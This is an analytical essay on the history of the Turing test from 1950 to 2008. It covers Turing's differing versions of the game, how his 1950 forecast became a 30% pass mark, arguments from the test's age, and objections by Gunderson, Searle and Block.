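# The Turing test from 1950 to 2008, and why its fifty-eight years say little about future progress

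## The test and the argument from its age

The Turing test compares a machine with a person through written conversation alone. A human interrogator types questions to hidden players, reads their typed answers and judges which are people and which are machines. The machine does well if the interrogator takes it for a person. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the original game in the philosophy journal *Mind* in October 1950. He meant it to replace the question whether machines can think, which he found "too meaningless" to deserve discussion. He guessed that machines would play it fairly well in about fifty years. No machine had passed by 2008, fifty-eight years after his proposal, but that delay is little evidence that a pass was still a long way off.

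### Players and verdicts

Turing called his 1950 game the "imitation game" and left its rules partly open. "Turing test" now usually means the version in which one hidden player is a machine and the interrogator must identify the human. In contests, the interrogator is also called the judge. The hidden players, human or machine, are called witnesses. Everyone types, so the interrogator can't identify the human by voice or face.

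In a three-party test, the interrogator questions a human and a machine and must say which is which. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, the machine's role is to bring about a wrong verdict, and the person's is to help the interrogator reach the right one. In a two-party test, the interrogator questions a single witness and says whether it is a human or a machine. Turing described a version of this simpler test in a radio broadcast two years after his paper. *Testing Turing's five minutes, parallel‐paired imitation game* reports that the organisers of the 2008 contest used two-party tests in the preliminary round and three-party tests in the final.

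The deception rate is the share of conversations in which the interrogator takes the machine for the human. Whether a rate is high depends on what guessing would produce, which is 50% in a three-party test because the interrogator chooses between one machine and one human. A rate well under 50% therefore means that interrogators could often tell which witness was the machine, and a rate near 50% means that they could not tell the two apart.

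A two-party test has no such fixed point. A coin would again give 50%, but interrogators need not split their verdicts evenly. One who calls every witness human produces a deception rate of 100%, and one who calls every witness a machine produces 0%, though neither has distinguished people from machines. The rate is informative only when compared with the share of real people whom the same interrogators judge to be human, which can be surprisingly low. In a 1991 contest described in Mark Halpern's *The Trouble with the Turing Test* (The New Atlantis, 2006), three of the ten judges mistook a woman answering questions about Shakespeare for a computer, some of them because she knew so much.

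In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2026) treat the three-party form as the more demanding, partly because the interrogator knows that exactly one witness is human and can compare the machine with a real person rather than an imagined one. They argue that a machine judged to be the human 50% of the time in a three-party test is indistinguishable from a person, whereas doing well in a two-party test shows that a machine is easy to mistake for one.

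Bored interrogators who click at random would also produce a 50% result. Jones and Bergen guarded against this by including among the machines ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s (a program written to hold a text conversation, before 2008 mostly by matching patterns to stored replies). If interrogators can pick out the human next to ELIZA but not next to another machine, inattention is a poor explanation of the difference. The number of conversations matters too. Five of the ten judges in 1991 took the winning program for a person, which is also 50%. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this does not show that even Turing's forecast was met, because such a small trial gives no strong grounds for a claim about the average interrogator.

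That forecast is the source of a second number, 30%, which is easy to confuse with the guessing level. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questions. Organisers and journalists have often used the remaining 30%, the implied deception rate, as a pass mark. *AISB Symposium on the Turing Test*, a report on a meeting held alongside the 2008 contest, gives it as the criterion of success there and traces it to Turing's prediction. Kevin Korb, objecting to a later claim that a program had passed, said that Turing meant the figures only as an expression of caution, never as defining conditions of the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise treats the percentage, the time limit and the number of exchanges as adjustable settings of the test, which Turing fixed only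 for his prediction.

### Three dates

The first date is 1950, when Turing published the proposal.

The second is October 2008, when the University of Reading in England hosted the final of the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for chatbots. Elbot, a chatbot by Fred Roberts of Hamburg, won. TechNewsWorld reported that it convinced three of the 12 judges that they could be chatting with a human. That 25% deception rate fell short of the 30% mark and was half of what guessing would give in a three-party test.

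The third is 2025, when Jones and Bergen first reported a pass in a controlled three-party test. The machines were language models, programs that learn from text to predict the next word and can therefore write text themselves. The most successful was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to play a particular kind of young person. Judges picked it over the human witness as the real person in 73% of its conversations.

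The reasoning below is from the position of someone in late 2008, who knew the first two dates but not the third.

### The argument from elapsed time

Someone who argues from elapsed time infers how much longer a goal will go unreached from how long it has gone unreached so far. For the Turing test, this argument has three versions, which are easy to confuse because they all draw on the same disappointing history. One starts from the number of years that have passed, another from the score in the contest, and the third from the record of people who predicted when the test would be passed. The three versions lead to different conclusions, and each needs its own assumption.

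The version from the years runs as follows.

1. Turing proposed the test in 1950.
2. From then until 2008, no machine passed it.
3. The chance of a pass in any coming year is no better than it was in the years already gone.
4. Therefore a pass is far off, or impossible.

The third premise, which extends the argument from the past to the future, is that the hazard rate is constant (a falling rate would support the argument even more). The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in the next period given that it has not happened yet. If the chance of a pass is *h* every year, the probability of 58 years without one is (1 − *h*)^58. That is about 0.2% if *h* is 10%, about 5% if *h* is 5%, and about 56% if *h* is 1%. A long run of failures is therefore evidence for a low rate, and if the rate never changes, it will stay low. At 1% a year, the average wait for a pass is a hundred years.

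In this calculation, the elapsed years only help to estimate *h*. If the rate is constant, the average remaining wait does not grow as the years pass. At a known rate of 1% a year, it is a century from 1950 and still a century from 2008. The calculation is no longer a reliable guide to the future if the rate changes, because a rate that climbs from almost nothing can produce 58 years without a success and then a success soon afterwards.

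A low constant rate also supports only the conclusion that success is far off, not that it is impossible. Success is impossible only if the rate is exactly zero, and no finite run of failures can distinguish a rate of zero from a very small one.

It is hard to find a named person who makes this version of the argument outright. The nearest candidate is Maurice Wilkes, a computer pioneer and Turing Award winner, who wrote in 1992 that "no tangible progress" had been made since 1950 towards machine intelligence as Turing had envisaged it. Halpern quoted the remark in The New Atlantis 14 years later and thought it was still true. But the remark describes the past 40 years and makes no forecast. Wilkes's main argument seems to have been different. Novak (1992), a computer scientist, took its essence in *Letter in response to M. V. Wilkes* to be that digital computers cannot simulate an analog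 brain, which, if true, would have been just as true in 1951. Novak also addressed the inference from delay, writing that missing "some estimated date" does not imply impossibility, and he rejected the claim that there had been no progress.

Halpern does not make the argument from the test's age either, although he was as scornful of the programs as anyone. He described their failure to pass as an empirical fact that "could in principle be reversed tomorrow". He mainly argued that a pass would not prove that a machine was thinking, and he recommended agnosticism about whether machines would ever be intelligent. The argument from age is therefore best treated as an inference people might draw from the history, rather than as a particular author's position.

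The version from the score takes the result of 2008 as a measurement.

1. A machine passes when its deception rate reaches a certain level.
2. In 2008 the best program in the contest reached 25%.
3. The score, set against the level required, measures how much of the way to a pass the programs had come.
4. Therefore the 2008 score shows how much of the distance had been covered and how much remained.

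This version does have named supporters, who were optimists. Kevin Warwick, the Reading professor who organised the contest, told reporters that two of the machines had come "very close to passing the Turing Test", according to TechNewsWorld. On the day of the final, the blog Rough Type reported that Elbot "came within a whisker" of passing, and gave the passing score as 30%.

A pessimist can use the same score. It is five-sixths of the 30% mark, and half of the 50% expected if judges in a three-party test were guessing. If programs took 58 years to gain 25 percentage points, then at the same pace they would reach 30% around 2020 and 50% in 2066. Neither Warwick nor Rough Type made this calculation, but readers roughly do when they hear that it took 58 years to fool a quarter of the judges.

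This argument assumes that the score measures progress towards the relevant ability. For that to hold, a program with none of the ability would have to fool nobody, and equal gains in the score would have to represent roughly equal amounts of progress. The methods that earned the first 25 points would also have to be capable, with more work, of earning the rest. If a program could reach 25% by a method that leads no further, its score would be a poor guide to how much work remained. Extrapolating to 2020 or 2066 also requires a steady pace of progress, which is close to the constancy assumed in the version of the argument based on years.

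The version from the forecasts concerns people's judgement about machines, and only indirectly the machines.

1. Early forecasters named dates by which machines would succeed.
2. The dates passed and the machines had not succeeded.
3. Later forecasters are no better at this than the early ones were.
4. Therefore later forecasts deserve little credence.

There is plenty of evidence for the first two premises. Turing's own date was about 2000, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy there is little doubt that the progress made by then would have disappointed him. Korb counts Turing among the more careful forecasters, compared with Herbert Simon, an early artificial intelligence researcher who in 1957 predicted success by 1967. A writer in the magazine Skeptic cited the claim in a 1955 proposal for an artificial intelligence research project that ten people could make significant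 progress in two months, and joked that the project was still going strong 50 years later. More modest forecasts were wrong too. Robert Epstein, the psychologist who organised the 1991 contest, predicted in 1993 that the computers would "get better each year", without setting a date for success. According to Halpern in 2006, the programs had instead fooled fewer judges over time.

If the third premise holds, the conclusion removes one reason for thinking a pass is near, namely that a well-informed person has said so. It doesn't show that a pass is far off, and it applies equally to a later forecaster who says a pass will take another century. To get from "the forecasters were wrong" to "it will take much longer", one must add that forecasters always name dates that are too early.

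The argument assumes that forecasters learn nothing. A forecaster in 2008 could have known which parts of conversation had turned out to be hard, understood why earlier methods had stalled, or had measurements that nobody had in 1957. If any of this improved the forecasts, the early failures would be a poor guide to later forecasts. The early record would be the right guide if forecasts had not improved, because each generation repeated the last one's mistakes or made promises to get funding. A speaker interviewed by Big Think recalled researchers who made such promises, telling the US Defense Department that with enough millions they could build the machine in ten years. The speaker said they failed, but added, "I wouldn't read a lot into that."

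## Turing's game and the rules he left open

Turing described at least three versions of his test between 1948 and 1952, and he did not say what score would count as success in any of them. Anyone who says that no machine passed the Turing test in 58 years is assuming that there was one test with a known pass mark.

### The man, the woman and the machine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) began with a game for three people and no machine. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit in one room. An interrogator (C), who may be of either sex, sits in another and knows them only as X and Y. The interrogator asks them questions to work out which is the man. The man tries to cause a wrong answer. In Turing's example, the interrogator asks about the length of X's hair, and the man replies that it is shingled (a short women's cut of the 1920s), with the longest strands about nine inches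 long. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. She can say that she is the woman, but this doesn't help, because the man can say the same.

The players write their answers or, better, type them. Turing's ideal was to connect the two rooms with a teleprinter, a machine that sends typed messages along a wire. Failing that, a go-between could repeat the questions and answers.

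He then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. Would the interrogator "decide wrongly as often" as in the game between a man and a woman? This comparison is the closest thing in the paper to a scoring rule, and it sets a relative standard. If men fool the interrogator in a fifth of their games, the machine has to do so in only about a fifth of its own.

Turing gave sample questions and answers to show what the method could probe, without saying whether the witness was a person or a machine. The interrogator asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a railway bridge in Scotland, and the witness declines: "I never could write poetry." The interrogator then asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The witness pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621, which is 100 too low. Finally, the interrogator poses a chess problem in which the interrogator has only a king and the witness,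 with a king and a rook, is to move. After 15 seconds, the witness checkmates with the rook.

A "witness" (Turing's word) who refuses to write a sonnet gives nothing away, since most people would refuse too. The chess problem has one right answer, which the witness has to work out from the position. An instant, correct sum would expose a machine, because people add five-digit numbers slowly and sometimes make mistakes. Turing assumed that the machine's best strategy was to give the answers a man would naturally give. Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, concludes that the game is about ordinary intelligence, mistakes included, so a machine could fail by being too good. Turing claimed that questions and answers could cover almost any field of human activity, while the separate rooms kept out what he thought irrelevant, such as looks. Witnesses may brag about their charm or strength,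 but the interrogator cannot ask them to prove it.

Turing's paper later gives a more searching example, in which the interrogator questions a witness about a sonnet it has written. The sonnet opens with Shakespeare's comparison to a summer's day. The interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the witness says it wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but the witness objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the interrogator points out that Christmas is a winter's day and that Dickens's genial Mr Pickwick would hardly mind the comparison, the witness replies that a winter's day means a typical one. Turing likened this to an oral examination, which shows whether a candidate understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". Each question depends on the previous answer, so a programmer could not easily have prepared the replies.

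### Chess in 1948 and a jury in 1952

Turing described the earliest version of his game, which used chess, in a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. Bishop reprints the passage in *The Imitation Game* (2009). Of the three men in the game, A and C are rather poor chess players, and B operates a "paper machine", working through a program's instructions by hand with pencil and paper. C sits in a separate room and plays against either A or the paper machine, with moves passed between the rooms. Turing thought that C "may find it quite difficult to tell which he is playing". He added that he had done a less tidy version of this experiment.

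C faces one opponent at a time, so the chess version is closer to a two-party test than to the 1950 game. It is also much narrower, since the players exchange only moves.

Turing described the last version of his game in *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), a radio discussion with the mathematician Max Newman, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. The BBC recorded it on 10 January and broadcast it twice that month. A jury replaced the single interrogator and questioned one witness at a time. Turing wanted each jury to judge "quite a number of times" and sometimes to face a real man. Otherwise, he said, the jurors could call every witness a machine without giving it proper thought. To pass, the machine had to fool a "considerable proportion" of the jury, but Turing did not specify what proportion that was.

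In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot examined the script. The jury could say anything to the witness, not just ask questions, and the machine could use "all sorts of tricks" to seem more like a man. Turing declined to define thinking and saw no need for the speakers to agree on a definition. He predicted that it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with, in Newman's phrase, "no questions barred".

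That puts the date at 2052 or later, half a century after the one in the 1950 paper. Proudfoot sees no conflict between the two forecasts. She considers it a myth that Turing predicted a pass for around the year 2000, because the 1950 forecast described something less than a pass. Turing may also have become more careful. A BBC producer who met him in 1950 suspected that a poor reception for the paper in *Mind* was making him "excessively cautious". Either way, someone in 2008 who went by Turing's later forecast would have expected to wait at least another 44 years.

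### How a forecast became a pass mark

Turing made his 1950 forecast in the sixth section of the paper, several pages after the criterion, where he stated his own beliefs before answering objections. He believed that "in about fifty years' time" computers could play well enough that the average interrogator would make the right identification at most 70% of the time after five minutes of questioning. He also estimated how much memory those computers would have. He called such beliefs conjectures and defended them as a guide to useful research. He did not write that a machine doing this well would pass the test.

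Turing's criterion compares the machine with a man playing the same part. His forecast omits that comparison and adds a date, a time limit and a percentage. It is also undemanding, because a machine could meet it exactly while interrogators still did much better than chance.

Organisers could easily turn Turing's 70% right into a pass mark of 30% wrong, and they had a practical reason to do so, because a contest needs a time limit and a target score. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, points out that the forecast is the least vague version of the test in Turing's paper, and that promoters of practical tests adopted it for this reason. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) dates the rise of practical tests to the early 1990s, when the Loebner Prize began. Bishop, writing the year after the 2008 contest, was careful to say that its organisers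 had tested Turing's prediction.

Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, trace the announcement of a pass in 2014 to organisers who read Turing's forecast as a rule for scoring. *Assessing LLMs in Art Contexts* (2025) repeats the mistake. Visitors to a science fair tried to tell human writing about artworks from a language model's and were right 51.4% of the time. The paper reports that this comfortably met "Turing's original benchmark of 30%". Turing set no such benchmark, and the result was close enough to guessing to satisfy a much stricter one. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) acknowledges that Turing set no strict threshold, and reports that later interpreters often use one of between 66.7% and 70% correct identifications. Even Kabbach, who prefers 50%, treats 70% as a baseline that Turing chose, and suggests that Turing wanted a reasonable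 goal for a task that already looked hard enough.

### What Turing left open

Turing did not say how long a game should last. In her entry on the Turing test in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (2024), Proudfoot notes that he did not even say there must be a limit, so interrogators might play until they are sure. Bishop observes that the five minutes in Turing's forecast could mean five minutes in total or five minutes with each witness. The organisers in 2008 chose the shorter option, which left about two and a half minutes for the program. When Temtsin and colleagues set no limit, interrogators took about 14 minutes on average to tell a person from a language model, and about 24 minutes to tell a man from a woman. The researchers found no sign that the length of a game affected accuracy, but the interrogators made only one mistake about the language model, so accuracy in those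 games hardly varied.

Turing did not fix the number of interrogators or games either. In the 1950 paper he mentions using "a number of interrogators" and compiling statistics, so one conversation is not enough, but he doesn't specify how many are. In a small contest, a single verdict can change the result. The 2008 contest had 12 judges, so one more mistaken judge would have raised Elbot's score from 25% to 33%, past the 30% mark.

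Turing was almost as vague about the interrogator's skill. In 1950 he asked for an "average" interrogator, and in 1952 for jurors who "should not be expert about machines". The philosopher Jack Copeland took "average" to exclude computer scientists, psychologists and others with relevant training. Kabbach, who quotes Copeland, thinks "an average interrogator" may also be a statistical idea, meaning the average of many people's verdicts. A contest organiser could satisfy both readings or only one, for instance by averaging the verdicts of experts.

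Turing also left open what the participants should be told. In the 1950 game the interrogator presumably knows that one witness is a machine, whereas a juror in the 1952 version knows only that the witness might be. In a 1972 experiment that Bishop mentions, the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby did not tell his interrogators that any of the patients they were interviewing was a computer program. Turing said even less about the human witness. The woman in the original game is there to help the interrogator, but he did not say whether a person playing against a machine should know about the machine, or should do more than answer truthfully. Kabbach worries that people competing to be taken for human will answer as they think a normal person ought to, rather than as they normally would.

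### Which game did he mean?

Turing asked what would happen when a machine took the part of A "in this game", and the only game he had described by then was about telling a man from a woman. Taken literally, his question requires the machine to pass for a woman. A few pages later he replaced the woman with a man, describing a computer playing A with "the part of B being taken by a man". He never said whether the object of the game had changed.

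Sterrett (2000), in *Turing's Two Tests For Intelligence*, argues that Turing's 1950 paper contains two tests that can give different results, and that the neglected first one is better. In that original game, a man and a machine each try to pass for a woman, in separate rounds, and the machine's score is compared with the man's. The man has to catch the answer that comes naturally to him and ask himself whether a woman would give it, so Sterrett thinks the test draws on resourcefulness and a critical attitude to one's own habitual responses. The man's performance sets the standard, but the machine doesn't have to resemble him. Sterrett believes this protects the game from many of the philosophical objections to the usual Turing test, in which the machine's whole task is to resemble a human. She defended the distinction again in *The Genius of the 'Original Imitation Game' Test* (2020).

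Saygin, Cicekli and Akman, in *Turing Test* (2000), also think the odd design makes a fair comparison. Neither the man nor the machine is a woman, so the interrogator compares two impostors who face the same difficulty. But they admit that Turing's paper is ambiguous, and they note that its questions about poetry, arithmetic and chess are awkward for the literal reading, because one wouldn't ask them to find out somebody's sex.

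On the standard reading, the machine has to pass for a human being of either sex. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the game this way, with no man-woman round. The textual evidence for this reading is good. Introducing a 2004 reprint of Turing's paper, Copeland cites the paper's use of a man in the part of B, a 1951 talk in which the aim is to "imitate a brain", and the 1952 broadcast, in which the machine has to "pretend to be a man". Copeland still uses the man-woman game to score the test. The machine imitates a human, and the score depends on whether interrogators go wrong as often as they do when a man imitates a woman. This reading explains Turing's "as often" question without requiring the machine to pose as a woman, and it seems to fit the three texts best.

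Other disagreements are about what the result would mean. The philosopher James Moor proposed that the game is an inductive test, in which doing well in rigorous trials would be good evidence of a machine's intelligence. If the machine played badly in later games, we could change our minds. In 1976 Moor framed the question as whether, on average, an interrogator's chance of picking out the machine is significantly greater than 50%. By that standard, a machine that only just fulfilled Turing's forecast would fail, given enough games to be sure of the figure.

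Proudfoot, in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, objects that Moor leaves out what Turing believed intelligence to be. In the 1948 report, just before the chess experiment, Turing wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. He called intelligence an "emotional concept". One man might see it in a machine and another not, because the second had found out the rules of its behaviour. Proudfoot concludes that for Turing the interrogator's reaction is part of what makes the machine intelligent, not merely evidence of something inside it. Philosophers call such a concept response-dependent. Michael Wheeler agrees that Turing thought of intelligence this way, but he connects the response to the concept differently, arguing that our reactions fix what the word "intelligence" refers to.

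The 1948 remark would explain why Turing wanted jurors who were not experts, since an expert might know the rules and so be unable to react naturally. It also implies that the deception rate can fall from one year to another because judges have learned how chatbots work, even if the programs are no worse.

Gonçalves doubts that Turing was specifying a practical experiment. He counts four pairings of players in the 1950 paper: man and woman, machine and woman, machine and machine, and machine and man. He compares this variation with the method that the physicist Ernst Mach considered basic to thought experiments, in which one imagines different conditions and sees how one's expectations change. On this reading, Turing could leave the rules open because a thought experiment doesn't need them.

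Gonçalves also offers an explanation for the role of sex in the game. In 1949 Jefferson, the neurosurgeon who later took part in the broadcast, had argued that sex hormones shape animal behaviour in ways no automaton could reproduce. A mechanical tortoise might fool a human onlooker, he said, but a real tortoise would find it a puzzling companion and a poor mate. Jefferson was using a real animal to expose an artificial one, and Gonçalves thinks player B is Turing's ironic reply. This would explain why B, the human rival, appears in the 1950 game but not in the versions before and after it. Turing's friend Robin Gandy, who called the paper propaganda, remembered Turing reading passages aloud "sometimes with a giggle".

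Turing may well have written the game mainly to win an argument and still have expected people to play it one day. He wrote that the only satisfactory support for his forecasts would come from "waiting for the end of the century and then doing the experiment described". Gonçalves (2024), in *Passed the Turing Test*, reads this as rhetoric, because Turing turned immediately to the research on learning machines needed in the meantime. Bishop, however, regards the chess game that Turing actually played in 1948 as partial evidence against reading the test as a thought experiment. Turing's 1952 advice to have each jury judge many times, mixing real men in with the machines, also suggests an experiment that somebody might run. Gonçalves further claims that there has never been a practical Turing test, because a valid player must learn its part without special preparation. That is hard to accept,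 because although Turing in 1951 called it cheating to arrange a machine's experiences so that they built up a structure decided beforehand, a year later he was content for the machine to use tricks.

### The same verdicts under different rules

Suppose that interrogators play 100 three-party games with a machine and take it for the human in 35 of them. Those figures are invented, but there are real ones for a man. Temtsin and colleagues, including Proudfoot, ran 37 man-woman games and 37 games with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Interrogators were wrong in 21 of the man-woman games, or 57%, and in one of the games with the language model.

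| Rule | What the machine needs | Result with 35 wrong verdicts in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast used as a pass mark | At least 30% wrong | Pass |
| Moor's comparison with guessing | Correct verdicts not significantly above 50% | Fail |
| Turing's "as often", with men who fool interrogators in 57% of games | About 57% wrong | Fail |
| Turing's "as often", with men who fool interrogators in 30% of games | About 30% wrong | Pass |

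Under Moor's rule, the machine fails because interrogators who were guessing would get 65 or more out of 100 right in only about two of every thousand such trials. Under Turing's own criterion, the result depends on how convincing the men are, so the same machine goes from failing to passing when it is compared with less convincing men.

The men in Temtsin's experiment were so convincing that interrogators did no better than guessing. The rate of 57% did not differ significantly from 50%, and with so few games the true rate could be well above or below 57%. If that result is typical, Turing's criterion and the guessing standard are nearly equivalent in practice, and the 30% mark is much easier than both. Elbot's 25% in 2008 was below even the 30% mark. Whether it also failed Turing's written criterion would depend on how often a man posing as a woman could have fooled the same 12 judges.

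## Disputes over what a pass would show

Philosophers argued about the Turing test for decades before any machine came close to passing it. Most critics held that a pass would not prove that a machine thinks, which is no reason to expect machines to fail. Several imagined a machine that had passed and asked what it still lacked. A few predicted that machines would fail, but their reasons had nothing to do with the age of the test.

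### Objections that Turing had already answered

Turing's 1950 paper replies to nine objections, and later writers continued to press at least three of them. According to the argument from consciousness, thinking requires awareness and feeling, and typed answers cannot reveal either, so a pass would not show thought. Turing replied that by this standard nobody could know that other people think, because the only way to be certain would be to be them. In practice we adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks", and he saw no reason to withhold it from machines. Schweizer (1998), as summarised by Saygin and colleagues, offers a good rejoinder. We trust other people's behaviour because we already know a great deal about the kind of creature they are, and we have no such history with machines. Doubt about a machine's consciousness could therefore remain reasonable after a pass, but the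 argument does not imply that an unconscious machine would give bad answers.

The second objection, named after Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the 1840s about an early design for a computer, is that machines can never originate anything. Turing answered that machines often surprised him. If someone attributed that surprise to a creative act by Turing himself, he said, the same would be true when a person or a book surprised him.

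The philosopher Richard Purtill, who had done some programming, took up a similar idea in 1971 and based a forecast on it. He argued that a program's output only carries out the instructions of the people who wrote it, whereas the behaviour of thinking beings is not mechanical. He called the game "just a battle of wits between the questioner and the programmer". He could not imagine a computer playing it successfully in the foreseeable future, and promised to eat his computer library if anyone had a notion of how to build one that could. Geoffrey Sampson replied in 1973 that most of the obstacles were practical and might be overcome. That seems right, since Purtill was judging by the programming techniques he could then imagine. Turing had already suggested another technique, educating a machine somewhat as one educates a child.

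The mathematical objection starts from results that Kurt Gödel and Turing proved in the 1930s. Any sufficiently strong formal system leaves some true statements unprovable, and any digital computer will answer some questions wrongly or not at all. If human minds have no such limit, an interrogator could expose the computer by asking one of those questions. Turing's short reply was that nobody had proved that human minds lack this limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies another weak step in the objection, the assumption that a mind without this particular limit could answer everything.

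If the objection were sound, it would count against a pass at any date. The interrogator would still have to find the right question for that particular machine, and the machine could reply "I don't know," as most people would.

### Good answers without thought

Keith Gunderson (1964) asked whether success in the game would show anything about thinking. As Saygin and colleagues retell it, he imagined an interrogator who puts a foot through a hole in a wall and has to judge, from the way someone steps on it, whether a man or a woman is on the other side. A box that drops a rock on the foot then replaces the man. Even if the interrogator goes wrong as often as before, we would not conclude that rocks can imitate. Gunderson's argument was roughly this:

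1. Thinking covers many different abilities.
2. Playing the imitation game is only one example, and a machine might manage it by means that involve no thought.
3. Success in the game therefore does not show that a machine thinks.

He compared Turing to a salesman who calls a vacuum cleaner "all-purpose" but can only show it sucking up dust.

John Stevenson objected in 1976 that a machine able to play the game well would be able to do an impressive range of other things. Moor similarly argued that an interrogator can use conversation to test, directly or indirectly, almost any activity we would count as evidence of thinking. Gunderson had expected this reply and thought that even the combined abilities would be narrow. Stevenson and Moor have the better case on breadth, because Gunderson's rock box has one response, while a witness may have to discuss a sonnet, add two numbers and solve a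 chess problem within a few minutes. Gunderson's other point, that the means matter as well as the result, is harder to dismiss.

The objection that a machine could pass without thinking also gives no reason to predict that machines will fail. Gunderson recalled the steam drill that outlasted the railway labourer John Henry, and wrote that "it proved that muscles were not needed for digging railway tunnels". If thinking is likewise not needed to pass the test, building a machine that passes may be easier than building one that thinks.

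Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) argued that it matters how a program produces its answers, using a thought experiment that became known as the Chinese room. Searle was directly disputing the claim that a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale understood stories. Given a story in which a man is served a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying, such a program could answer that he had not eaten it, though the story does not say so. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese texts and a set of English rules for matching the symbols by shape. People outside pass in questions, and by following the rules he passes back answers as good as a native speaker's.

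1. By following the program, Searle could answer questions in Chinese like a native speaker.
2. He would still not understand a word of Chinese.
3. A computer running the program has nothing that he lacks in the room.
4. Running a program is therefore not enough for understanding, and neither is passing the Turing test.

The best-known answer is the systems reply. It holds that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system may understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle responded that he could memorise everything and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. He said that the suggestion that he would contain a separate subsystem that understood Chinese begged the question, and that such a subsystem would know only that "squiggle-squiggle" is followed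 by "squoggle-squoggle".

Searle's response assumes that if he does not understand Chinese, nothing inside him can, which is what his opponents deny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a counterexample by Cole (1984), who imagined that each of his own neurons was conscious. None of them would understand English, although together they would produce someone who did. Intuitions about one level of a system may therefore be a poor guide to another. However, the systems reply does not establish that the system understands anything. Searle's argument challenges the view that a pass is conclusive but does not disprove it.

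The first premise of John Searle's Chinese room argument is that the person in the room passes the Turing test. The argument is therefore not a prediction about the test, though it is easy to mistake for one because Searle meant it to apply to all digital computers, present and future.

### A table of every conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block described a much simpler machine. A large team of programmers lists every conversation that two parties could type in an hour in which one side's replies are all sensible. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After each further sentence, it repeats the search using everything typed so far. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say if her nephew asked her to answer silly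 questions at a keyboard.

1. Such a machine could reply sensibly to anything the interrogator typed within the hour.
2. It would only be looking up replies that its programmers had thought of, so it would have "the intelligence of a toaster".
3. The capacity to reply sensibly is therefore not enough for intelligence.

Block defends the second premise with the example of a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves to the other board. His play seems brilliant, but once we know his method, we stop giving him credit for the moves.

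The obvious difficulty is the size of the table. A keyboard of 30 symbols allows 30^1,000 strings of 1,000 characters, or about 10^1477. At five characters a word, each string is only 200 words long, about a minute of speech. Block considered a similar figure for an hour-long test. If the test took 100 sentences, with 10^15 meaningful choices for each, there would be 10^1500 strings, more than the number of particles in the universe.

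Most strings of 1,000 characters are gibberish, and the table could leave them out. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) allows for this by using an estimate that English carries about one bit of information per character, which reduces the count to about 2^1,000, or 10^301.

Shieber calculated that a table of replies for every possible conversation would outgrow the universe after only a short exchange. He assumed that the universe could store one bit in every cube about 10^-35 metres across, the size below which physicists expect any attempt to store information to create a black hole. The universe could then hold fewer than 10^184 bits, which he rounded up to 10^200. Each extra bit of conversation doubles the table, so 10^200 bits of storage would run out after about 670 bits of conversation, or 140 words. Even if the universe could hold 10^1000 times as much, the limit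 would be only about 800 words.

A store that size would also be useless in conversation, because signals would take billions of years to cross it. *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) allowed for the time needed to fetch an answer and cut the limit to about 27 seconds. A store one mile in radius, holding a terabit in each cubic centimetre, would cover less than six seconds of conversation.

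Shieber's argument also depends on sampling, because a machine could get by with a tiny table if its programmers knew the questions in advance. If a machine can handle fewer than half of all possible conversations, the chance that it does well in more than 75 out of 100 chosen at random is below about 1 in 500, and with larger samples the chance soon becomes negligible. But real interrogators don't choose at random. They tend to say hello and ask where the witness lives, and a programmer can prepare for that. Block suggested a hybrid with a smaller table and a bag of tricks like ELIZA's. Shieber's limit on storage does not rule out such a machine, so it would take good questions to expose it.

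Block's more direct answer to complaints about size was that he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, so the machine only has to be conceivable. At a conference in 1978, the philosopher Daniel Dennett had proposed amending the claim so that a machine counts as intelligent only if it replies sensibly without an explosive search. Block pointed out that this makes the machine's inner workings part of the definition, which was what he had wanted to show. *Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes this, arguing that the fault lies in the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes.

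Shieber accepts that the machine is logically possible, which seems the right way to settle the dispute. Block's argument works against anyone who defines intelligence as passing the test, but it gives almost no reason to doubt the intelligence of a real machine that has passed, because a real machine cannot be using his complete table. Proudfoot reports that Copeland found a similar reply, based on the practical limits of storage, in Turing's 1952 broadcast.

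Block's machine passes by design, so his argument doesn't predict failure either. Shieber's arithmetic implies failure, but only for machines that memorise whole conversations. René Descartes reached a broader conclusion in the seventeenth century. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says that reason is a universal instrument, while a machine would need a different "organ" for every situation in life, which is impossible in practice. Shieber's figures support the claim that so many organs would be impractical. They do not show that a machine must work that way, because a program that composes its replies doesn't need an entry for each conversation.

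### Questions that need a human life

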